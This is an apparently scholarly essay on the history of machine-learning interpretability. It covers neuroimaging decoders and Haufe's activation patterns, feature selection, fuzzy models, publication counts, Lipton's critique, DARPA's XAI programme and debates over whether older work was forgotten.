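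A program can choose voxels by testing each one separately before training, but Gotsopoulos (2018) notes that this may discard voxels that are informative only in combination. Methods such as the lasso choose inputs while fitting the model. The organisers listed the choice between these approaches as an open question.

Other questions concerned whether a decoder that predicts well also locates a mental function. The organisers suggested that, with enough data, a sophisticated decoder could probably tell stimuli apart better than chance from readings of any brain region. Frightening pictures, for instance, might speed up the heartbeat and so change blood flow everywhere. A successful decoder would then show that a region carries some information about the picture, but not that the region specialises in it. Decoders are also hard to visualise, because they use patterns spread across the whole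 brain image and no single map can represent a nonlinear decoder.

The organisers wanted confidence intervals and significance tests for the regions a decoder picks out. They also doubted the usual accuracy figures, because researchers tended to compare patients with healthy volunteers, which probably made decoders look better than they would be in the general population. A decoder that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people may have learned signs that other dementias share. It may also rely on differences in age, sex or head movement. The organisers asked whether to remove such influences from the data beforehand or include them in the model.

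The first workshop in the series, at NIPS 2011, had centred on two panel discussions, one about the interpretability of machine-learning findings and the other about a paradigm shift in neuroscience. The organisers found the debate inspiring, but they mentioned no conclusions in their summary.

Hansen and Rieger, in *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, describe how researchers in the 1990s, well before these workshops, trained neural networks on brain scans and mapped how much each voxel contributed. One team compared nine ways of making such maps. Others estimated chance variation by splitting the data in half and comparing the results, then divided each voxel's score by its standard deviation. This work already partly met the workshop organisers' request for error margins.

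### Fewer variables at ESANN

*Making machine learning models interpretable* (2012), by Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa, introduced the session in Bruges. They argued that a model is powerless in practice unless people can interpret it, and that "almost no problem is interpretable in practice" if the model keeps all its variables. There may be thousands of variables, many of them probably irrelevant.

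They described two ways to reduce the number. Feature selection keeps some of the original variables and discards the rest, while feature extraction combines them into a few new ones. The best-known extraction method, principal component analysis, makes each new variable a weighted sum of the old ones, such as

0.8 × age + 0.5 × blood pressure − 0.3 × pulse

Vellido and colleagues thought people could still interpret a linear combination of the original variables, because they can trace it back to those variables. Nonlinear methods build more complicated combinations that rarely allow this. In medicine, they wrote, constructed variables are often unacceptable even when they suit the problem, unless someone can easily convert the results back into the original measurements. Physicians need a clear basis for a decision, and it has to fit their guidelines, which often use simple scores.

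Their example of successful selection was a model that distinguishes two kinds of malignant brain tumour, glioblastomas and metastases. It used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which takes readings at many frequencies that reflect the chemicals in the tissue. The researchers started with almost 200 variables and removed the least useful ones step by step until a simple linear model needed only three. In a small test on 40 new patients, only ten of whom had metastases, a version with five frequencies had an AUC of 0.86.

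Vellido and colleagues also claimed that medical experts will accept only models with few variables. The neurologists in Pazzani's first dementia study had cared more about whether a model made medical sense than about its size. A specialist with the same priorities might want to know how the three frequencies relate to the tumours before relying on them.

The introduction's discussion of rule extraction sets a more demanding goal, which is to check that a classifier works by "using the right variables in the right way". An expert can compare the extracted rules with existing knowledge, as part of the kind of hazard analysis engineers carry out on safety-critical systems. The rules can also help trace a surprising prediction to an outlier or a fault in the data.

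Feature selection deals only with the first half of this goal. Asthma would look reasonable on a list of variables for predicting death from pneumonia, but the pneumonia models used it in the wrong way. Physicians knew enough to recognise that mistake, but the NIPS workshop organisers often dealt with questions where nobody had such knowledge.

The nine papers in the ESANN session covered a much wider range than the choice of variables:

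| Subject | What the method offers |
|---|---|
| Predicting survival times | A scoring system that users can read like a nomogram |
| Classification trees | A picture of the input data in each final group |
| Gene activity | Selected genes, grouped by biological meaning |
| Flattened maps of complex data | A quality score for each point on the map |
| Self-organising maps (grids that place similar cases together) | A display of where the map stretches or compresses the data |
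| Images with many wavelengths | A map that also takes known classes into account |
| Medical classification | A model that includes experts' judgments of which classes are similar |
| Similarity between cases | A network linking cases that the classifier treats as alike |
| Data of mixed types | A neural network that compares each case with stored examples, even if values are missing |

Only the first three are mainly about the inputs a model uses. Most of the others help people see how cases relate to each other. A physician who asks why a model classified a tumour as a metastasis might find it useful to see the most similar earlier patients, and that answer would not rank any variables.

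Paulo Lisboa, one of the session's organisers, introduced a follow-up in 2013 with Vanya Van Belle. They listed three requirements for a useful interpretable model. It should connect with experts' knowledge, work safely across the full range of possible inputs, and represent nonlinear effects accurately. A short list of variables satisfies none of these by itself. The tumour model, for instance, could still give a confident answer for a kind of tumour missing from its training data. Van Belle and Lisboa called it a hypothesis that simpler models are more interpretable, and the 2013 session explored it.

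Vert, Goldenberg and Leslie, who organised another NIPS workshop in 2012, on computational biology, also invited papers on feature selection. In their announcement, they listed it as one technique among several and did not present it as a way to interpret models.

### An input that carries no signal

A model can depend on an input that has nothing to do with what the researcher is studying. Biessmann presented work on this problem at the 2012 NIPS workshop in *On the Interpretability of Linear Multivariate Neuroimaging Analyses* (2012). A larger team that included him gave a full account in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013).

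Their simplest example has two measurement channels, which could be electrodes on the scalp. The first records the brain signal that interests the researcher, plus interference from the heartbeat. The second records only the heartbeat. Here are some invented readings:

| Brain signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
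| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A researcher who takes large weights as a sign of brain activity would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels, although the second contains none of it.

The second channel is a suppressor, like one of the inputs in Hoffman's example. The weights describe the model correctly. Shuffling channel 2's readings stops the heartbeat from cancelling and makes the predictions go wrong, so Breiman's permutation test would also count the channel as important. Both the weights and the test show which inputs the model uses, but it is a mistake to read them as showing where the brain signal is.

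In another of their examples, the channel without any signal gets the larger weight. The two conditions differ only in channel 1, which on its own has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition. Channel 2 has almost no correlation with the condition, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, so adding channel 2 raises the correlation to 0.92. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, partly because the readings in channel 2 vary much less. With standardised weights, channel 2 would still have a little under half the weight of channel 1, even though it contains no signal.

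The same problem can occur with measurements from different times. Suppose a decoder predicts whether a volunteer has just seen a picture by subtracting the brain activity before the picture from the activity after it. Both measurements get large weights, so someone reading the weights could conclude that the brain responded before the picture appeared.

Haufe and colleagues describe how a surgeon who relied on a decoder's weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue involved in an important function and spare tissue that isn't. The same weights are fine for a device that lets a paralysed person communicate through brain signals, because only predictive accuracy matters there.

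Choosing fewer inputs does not solve this. The lasso and stability selection would tend to keep the heartbeat channel because it improves predictions in nearly every sample. They can also leave out a channel that does contain the signal if another channel records it equally well. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, which uses Haufe's method, therefore warns against giving a biological meaning to raw weights or selected features.

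### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models from forward models. A backward model, such as a decoder, calculates the variable of interest from the measurements. A forward model describes how that variable shows up in the measurements. It has a number for each channel that gives the strength and direction of the signal there. They call these numbers an activation pattern.

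Their remedy converts the weights of a linear decoder into such a pattern. For a decoder with one output, the formula is

a = Σₓw / σ²

where w is the list of weights, Σₓ is the table of variances and covariances of the channels, and σ² is the variance of the decoder's output. In practice, an analyst can run the decoder on all the data, calculate the covariance of each channel with the output, and divide by σ².

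In the heartbeat example, the output has a variance of 0.25. Its covariance with channel 1 is also 0.25, and its covariance with channel 2 is zero. The pattern is therefore

channel 1: 0.25 / 0.25 = 1

channel 2: 0 / 0.25 = 0

which is where the signal really is. An ordinary regression that predicts each channel from the decoder's output gives the same numbers, and Lucas Parra and colleagues had proposed this in 2005.

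To test the method, Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square. They placed a signal in the upper and lower left corners and a source of interference in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets and compared each method's map with the true location of the signal.

| Map | Average correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Decoder weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
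| Decoder weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Decoder weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the condition | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the condition | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns calculated from the decoders | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three sets of decoder weights included large values in the upper right corner, where there was only interference. These values were so consistent across the data sets that they would have passed a significance test. The simulation favoured the remedy because the data followed the linear forward model it assumes. Interference also made up six times as much of the recordings as the signal did, and weaker interference would presumably have distorted the weights less.

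Nobody knows the true map for real recordings, so the researchers checked whether their results were physically plausible. They extracted five rhythms of about ten cycles a second from five minutes of data, recorded by 59 electrodes on the scalp of a person sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed. They could use physics to predict how strongly each electrode should pick up a rhythm from one small area of the brain. The activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with such predictions, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the raw weights. The weights were largest over the middle of the head for all five rhythms, although three of the rhythms came from the back. This is good evidence for using patterns with scalp recordings, where signals spread and overlap heavily, but it comes from only one person.

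### What the patterns leave uncertain

For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the condition, so a researcher can calculate it one channel at a time without training a decoder. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such a decoder improves prediction but adds nothing to what the older, voxel-by-voxel analysis can show about location. This weakens one of the arguments for decoding, since the NIPS organisers had hoped it would reveal networks the older analysis missed. The equivalence is not exact for decoders with a penalty, though in the simulation the patterns from these decoders were no more accurate than the simple covariances.

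The accuracy of a pattern also depends on the accuracy of its decoder. If the decoder doesn't remove the heartbeat completely, some of the heartbeat remains in its output, and channel 2 will appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a decoder's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. Even with an accurate decoder, the method cannot separate brain processes that occur together. If volunteers always move their eyes when they see a face, the pattern for faces will include regions that control eye movements.

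The surgeon would need more than a pattern to know whether removing a region would cause harm, because the region may reflect a signal that originates elsewhere. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly list as a limit of decoding models that they generally do not describe how the brain processes information.

Later users of the method have added further cautions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports only the size of each value in a pattern, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the analyst labels the two conditions. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* strongly recommends using the converted model only for interpretation, because it may predict new brain responses poorly.

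The conversion also hides how the decoder works. If the second electrode in the heartbeat example came loose and read zero, the decoder's output would change from 1, 0, 1, 0 to 4, 3, −1, −2. An engineer could predict this from the weights but not from the pattern, where that electrode's value is zero. The engineer therefore needs a different explanation of the decoder than the neuroscientist does.

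Some researchers avoid interpreting weights by using the searchlight method. They train a separate decoder on the small ball of tissue around each voxel and map the decoders' accuracy. High accuracy shows that there is information somewhere in the ball. Gotsopoulos reports that critics object to this method because it ignores patterns spread across the brain and makes locations less precise.

### When single inputs mean little

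Maps of input importance suit brain scans because every voxel has a location. Researchers can align scans from different people, so a voxel's score refers to roughly the same place in each brain, and a neuroscientist may know what that place does.

A pixel in an ordinary photograph has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may belong to the sky in one picture and to a dog's ear in the next, so averaging its importance over thousands of pictures gives little insight into what a network has learned. Reducing the number of variables doesn't help either, because no three pixels are enough to reliably distinguish dogs from cats, even though three frequencies might be enough to tell two tumours apart.

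A local explanation can mark the pixels that mattered in one photograph. If it marks a dog's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the network responded to the ear's shape, the texture of the fur, or the edge against the background. *Semi-supervised generative and discriminative adversarial learning for motor imagery-based brain–computer interface* describes a similar problem with networks that decode brain recordings. It argues that existing methods are good at identifying which observations affected a decision but do not explicitly describe the underlying patterns that the network commonly uses. Haufe's conversion has no general formula for nonlinear models, so it is of limited help here.

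Hansen and Rieger quote a distinction between interpreting the concepts a model has learned and explaining its decisions by identifying the relevant inputs. Discussions of feature selection in 2012 were mostly about inputs, whereas Hinton had looked for concepts in his family-tree network in 1986. A score for each input could have shown that "Colin" mattered to an answer, but not that the hidden units represented him as English and in the youngest generation.

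## When did "interpretability" become the standard word?

Researchers in fuzzy modelling had been using the word "interpretability" in paper titles for at least ten years before the organisers of the 2012 meetings in Bruges and at NIPS used it.

A fuzzy model is a set of if-then rules with graded terms. Two rules for a ventilation system might be "if the room is warm, run the fan at 40 per cent" and "if the room is hot, run the fan at 90 per cent". Ordinary rules would need an exact temperature at which warm becomes hot. In a fuzzy model, a room at 26 degrees can be warm to a degree of 0.6 and hot to a degree of 0.4, and the model blends the two rules:

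fan speed = 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60 per cent

Such rules are easy to read, especially if an expert wrote them. But Guillaume (2001) points out in *Designing fuzzy inference systems from data* that rules that come only from experts may be inaccurate for complex systems, so researchers began to derive them from data. The paper's subtitle is "An interpretability-oriented review". Two years later, Jorge Casillas and colleagues edited the book *Interpretability Issues in Fuzzy Modeling*.

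A learning program that adjusts the terms to reduce the model's error can make them hard to tell apart. If "warm" ends up covering 24 to 33 degrees and "hot" covers 25 to 34, the predictions may improve, but the two words mean almost the same thing and the rules no longer tell a reader much. The number of rules is another problem. With ten inputs and three terms for each, a complete set has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) criticises fuzzy modelling on both counts. Standard fuzzy systems have a flat structure, without intermediate concepts like those in Shapiro's chess trees, so they cope badly with many inputs. Zhou's *Low-level interpretability and high-level interpretability* (2008) treats the two problems separately, with the low level concerning the graded terms and the high level the rules.

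Statisticians and machine-learning researchers also used the word, but interchangeably with others. In 1998 Greg Ridgeway and colleagues published a paper with "Interpretable" in its title, but complained in its opening sentence (quoted by Hansen and Rieger) that work on combining models by voting had "marginalized the importance of comprehensibility". Kodratoff had used "comprehensibility" in his 1994 manifesto, and Breiman graded models on "interpretability" in 2001.

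### Counting keywords

Several researchers have counted publications that contain particular phrases. *Interpretable machine learning*, by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, dates the start of rapid growth in their use to about 2015. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, puts it at 2017. The counts in *Unboxing the Black Box*, by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), suggest 2018.

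| Count | Where they searched | Main phrases | Start of rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molnar and colleagues | Web of Science and Google searches, up to August 2020 | "Interpretable Machine Learning", "Explainable AI" | About 2015 |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Scopus, 2012 to December 2019 | "Interpretable Artificial Intelligence", "Explainable Artificial Intelligence", "XAI" | 2017 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science, all years | "Explainable Artificial Intelligence", "Interpretable Machine Learning" | 2018 |

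Some of the disagreement comes from searching for different phrases in different databases, and more of it may come from the shape of the curves. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 4 works on "Interpretable Machine Learning" from 2014 and 960 from 2024, an average growth of 73 per cent a year. A count that grows steadily at that rate is always about nine times as large as it was four years earlier, so its graph seems to start rising about four years before the last date shown, whenever someone draws it. The evidence for a real turning point is stronger for "Explainable Artificial Intelligence", because the same database had two works with that phrase from 2017 and 22 from 2018.

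Phrase counts also miss work that used other words. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote about explaining "individual classifications", and Craven and Shavlik about "comprehensible" descriptions of networks. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) trace research on interpretable machine learning back to the 1990s and note that the early papers often contain neither term. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had similar trouble searching for work on "mechanistic interpretability", a recent name for translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. They missed relevant papers that did not use the phrase and found irrelevant ones from biology, physics and engineering.

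These are raw counts, and the total number of machine-learning papers was also growing. If interpretability papers and machine-learning papers overall both triple, researchers have not become more interested in interpretability.

Counts that cover more communities can give very different results. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar (2018) found in *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* that about a third of contributions to explainable AI came from the fuzzy logic community, which Molnar and colleagues do not mention in their short history. Mencar belonged to that community. SCI2S's *Journal Contributions*, a list of papers on fuzzy modelling kept at the University of Granada, includes one he co-wrote in 2002 on generating "human-understandable knowledge from data".

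### A workshop and a research programme

After 2012, deep neural networks spread to many tasks on which older methods had failed. Interest in explanation then revived, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), because users could not tell how the systems reached their decisions and developers often did not understand how their own systems worked.

In 2016 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest conferences, included a Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning. That August DARPA invited proposals for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), a four-year programme that began in 2017. Its manager, David Gunning, wanted techniques that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

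The phrase "explainable AI" also predates DARPA's programme. Michael van Lent and colleagues used it in 2004 for a system that explained the behaviour of simulated soldiers, and DARPA had funded the Explainable Expert Systems project in the 1980s. But the new programme attached funding to the label, and after 2017 many researchers used "explainable AI" and "interpretability" for much the same work.

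### Lipton's objection

At the ICML workshop, Zachary Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and such claims were not quite scientific. After reading the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined.

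He found that researchers wanted interpretable models for at least five purposes: to trust a model, to form hypotheses about causes, to judge whether it would work under new conditions, to get more information from it, and to check that its decisions were fair. In each case, they cared about something that accuracy on test data does not measure. One of his examples is the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk.

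These purposes can conflict. The company behind Hoadley's scorecards, by then named FICO, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. A borrower who understands her score can improve it by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more. That doesn't make her more able to repay a loan, so the score becomes a worse predictor for people like her.

Lipton also separated several properties that people had called interpretability. A person might be able to work through every step of a model's prediction in a reasonable time. Each part of the model might have an intuitive meaning. Or researchers might understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution. Such a proof can exist for a linear model with thousands of inputs, even though no person could work through its predictions in a reasonable time. A very small neural network may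 be simple enough to work through but lack such a proof. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature.

Even a short linear model can be hard to interpret. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Doctors are more likely to vaccinate people in these groups, so without those inputs vaccination can appear to raise the risk of flu.

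He put after-the-fact explanations in a separate category because they can be informative without showing how a model works. People explain their decisions this way, so someone who calls human decision-makers interpretable and neural networks black boxes may be using two different meanings of "interpretable".

Hansen and Rieger replied that much of this was not new. In a 1993 review of explanation in expert systems, Swartout and Moore had already listed five requirements. An explanation should be faithful to the system, understandable to its user and detailed enough to justify the decision, and it should add little work to building the system and not slow it down. Hansen and Rieger found close parallels between the first three and Lipton's list. But Swartout and Moore listed what a good explanation needs, which does not answer Lipton's main point that people who agreed on the word wanted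 different things.

Later definitions support Lipton, because they still differed after the word had become standard. According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt, Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that are readable by design and "explainable" for black boxes that are explained afterwards. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "interpretability" for understanding a system's internal workings and "explainability" for understanding its outputs. Hinton's study of hidden units in his family-tree network would count as interpretability under Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition but not under Rudin's, because he did not design the network to be readable.

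### Why the mid-2010s?

Historians of the field have given technical, legal and financial reasons for the timing. The legal reason is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied from 2018. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, write that the debate became prominent particularly after the GDPR introduced a right to explanation. Whether the GDPR created such a right is disputed. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say that many readers interpret this as a right to an explanation. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that such a right is not legally binding and that the regulation does not prohibit black-box models.

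The European rules could have influenced research even though their meaning was uncertain, and Lipton was already discussing them in 2016. But a demand for explanations creates a research problem mainly when the models in use are hard to explain. American law had required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, but lenders could do so with scorecards, and no research field called interpretability grew out of the requirement.

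Funding is a plausible explanation for the spread of "explainable AI". The phrase was rare in Web of Science until 2017, when DARPA's programme began, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues connect the growth in publications with the research agendas of governments and their agencies. But the programme cannot explain the ICML workshop or LIME, because both came before any of its research. The GDPR and DARPA's programme arrived too close together for yearly counts to separate their effects.

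The technical explanation is the most convincing. Neural networks were just as opaque in the 1990s, but researchers who worried about a network could often use a simpler model instead. The pneumonia team chose logistic regression and, by the measure in its 1997 comparison, lost little accuracy. After 2012, readable models were far less accurate than neural networks on photographs, speech and text, so anyone who wanted both accuracy and understanding had to find ways to explain the network itself.

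### Was there an explainability winter?

Mueller and colleagues, including William Clancey, who had built NEOMYCIN, wrote their review for DARPA's programme. They divide the history into generations of systems. The first two cover expert systems and the tutoring programs that grew out of them, and the third emerged in the mid-2010s. In between, they see an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, with little new research. Their evidence is a graph of the number of relevant publications they found from each year. They attribute the lull to the decline of expert systems and to general doubts about whether AI could produce useful tools.

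Researchers were busy trying to explain neural networks and statistical models in the same years. Towell and Shavlik published M-of-N in 1993, and Andrews and colleagues surveyed rule extraction in 1995. TREPAN and the lasso followed in 1996. Breiman's permutation importance, Friedman's partial dependence plots and Guillaume's review appeared in 2001. By 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko were explaining single predictions from any classifier.

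Mueller and colleagues knew some of this work. Their reading list for explainable classifiers includes Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's from 2008 and Baehrens and colleagues' from 2010, but the list appears in the section on third-generation systems, which makes the two decades look emptier than they were. The graph also depends on how widely the reviewers searched, since they had added nearly 200 references to an edition published a year earlier.

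They also mention exceptions to the winter, including work on Bayesian networks, reasoning from similar past cases, and tutoring. One tutoring program, SHERLOCK, taught people to find faults in electronic circuits. In a test published in 1995, apprentices with three years' experience trained on it and then outperformed practitioners with ten years or more. The test evaluated the whole course of training, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed.

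Confalonieri and colleagues date the decline differently, saying that interest in explanation subsided after the mid-1980s along with interest in expert systems. By that dating, the later Explainable Expert Systems papers and Wick and Thompson's REX appeared during the decline, whereas Mueller and colleagues place both in the productive second generation.

"Winter" fairly describes research on explanation facilities for users of expert systems. Even there, the decline may have been more in the number of systems than in interest in explaining them. If the number of new expert systems and the number of papers on explaining them both fell by 80 per cent, explanation would get as much attention per system as before.

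### Where the histories begin

Molnar and colleagues, who worked in a statistics department, start with Gauss and regression, continue through rule-based machine learning to random forests, and do not mention MYCIN. Confalonieri and colleagues start with expert systems, as do Mattioli and colleagues when they turn to AI. Bau's history emphasises Turing and the researchers who developed back-propagation.

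The starting point of a history affects its conclusions. Mattioli and colleagues compare explainable AI with the philosophy of science and argue that both moved independently from deductive explanations to statistical ones. They trace AI's shift from MYCIN's rules to approximations of machine-learning models. This sequence holds only if statistics is left out. Hoffman was using regression to describe clinicians' judgments in 1960, more than a decade before MYCIN, and statisticians continued to work on variable importance throughout the period of expert systems.

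A history that starts with regression covers the origins of importance scores and sparse models, but largely omits users who ask a system for its reasons and Clancey's discovery that an accurate trace may not justify a decision. One that starts with neural networks covers the search for concepts in hidden units well, but leaves out the lenders and physicians who needed reasons for single cases. These communities overlapped too little for any one of them to be the origin of the field.

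### Was the older work forgotten?

Hansen and Rieger state that Lipton was unaware of Swartout and Moore's review, and that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim were also unaware of it when they wrote their influential 2017 paper. Hansen and Rieger infer this because the later papers discuss similar topics without citing the review. The inference is reasonable, but an author can know a paper and choose not to cite it. Lipton did know some older work, since he cited the lasso and Ridgeway's 1998 paper. He seems to have known the statistical and machine-learning literature better than the literature on expert systems.

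Some of the older work was remembered. Breiman's paper on random forests had more than 60,000 citations by September 2020, according to Molnar and colleagues, though many people must have cited it only for its prediction method. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote Michalski's comprehensibility postulate at length. One of them, Francisco Herrera of the University of Granada, had co-edited the 2003 book on fuzzy modelling. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites the book on MYCIN, Michalski's article, and Craven and Shavlik.

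A few citations in surveys do not show what most researchers read, and a researcher may learn about MYCIN or TREPAN from a survey without citing the original. A shared keyword may also be weak evidence that two papers build on the same earlier work. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) compared documents by their references and by their vocabulary and found that the two kinds of similarity often disagree, though its main example was a collection of management studies rather than papers on interpretability.

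A better test would follow citations over time and allow for the growth of the field. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers on explanation cited MYCIN in 2010, and 100 of 10,000 in 2020. The number of citations would have doubled, but the share of papers citing MYCIN would have fallen from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. *Keeping Score* (2025) uses similarly adjusted figures, called forgetting curves, to study CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Such a curve could show that MYCIN was losing attention, but not whether this was because researchers had never heard of it or because they considered it irrelevant to neural networks.

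Researchers also neglected methods of testing explanations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) repeats an earlier count of the 23 papers at a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which found that only four cited relevant social science and none tested anything empirically. Suermondt and Cooper had tested explanations on doctors and medical students 24 years before the workshop.

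Researchers have since had a similar argument about mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe how it developed largely on blogs and forums, apart from the academic study of language models. Many academic language researchers accused the mechanistic researchers of "rediscovering" methods that the academics already had. The mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Both groups now use probing, which tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Probing is much older than the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", so a search for that phrase alone will miss its early history.
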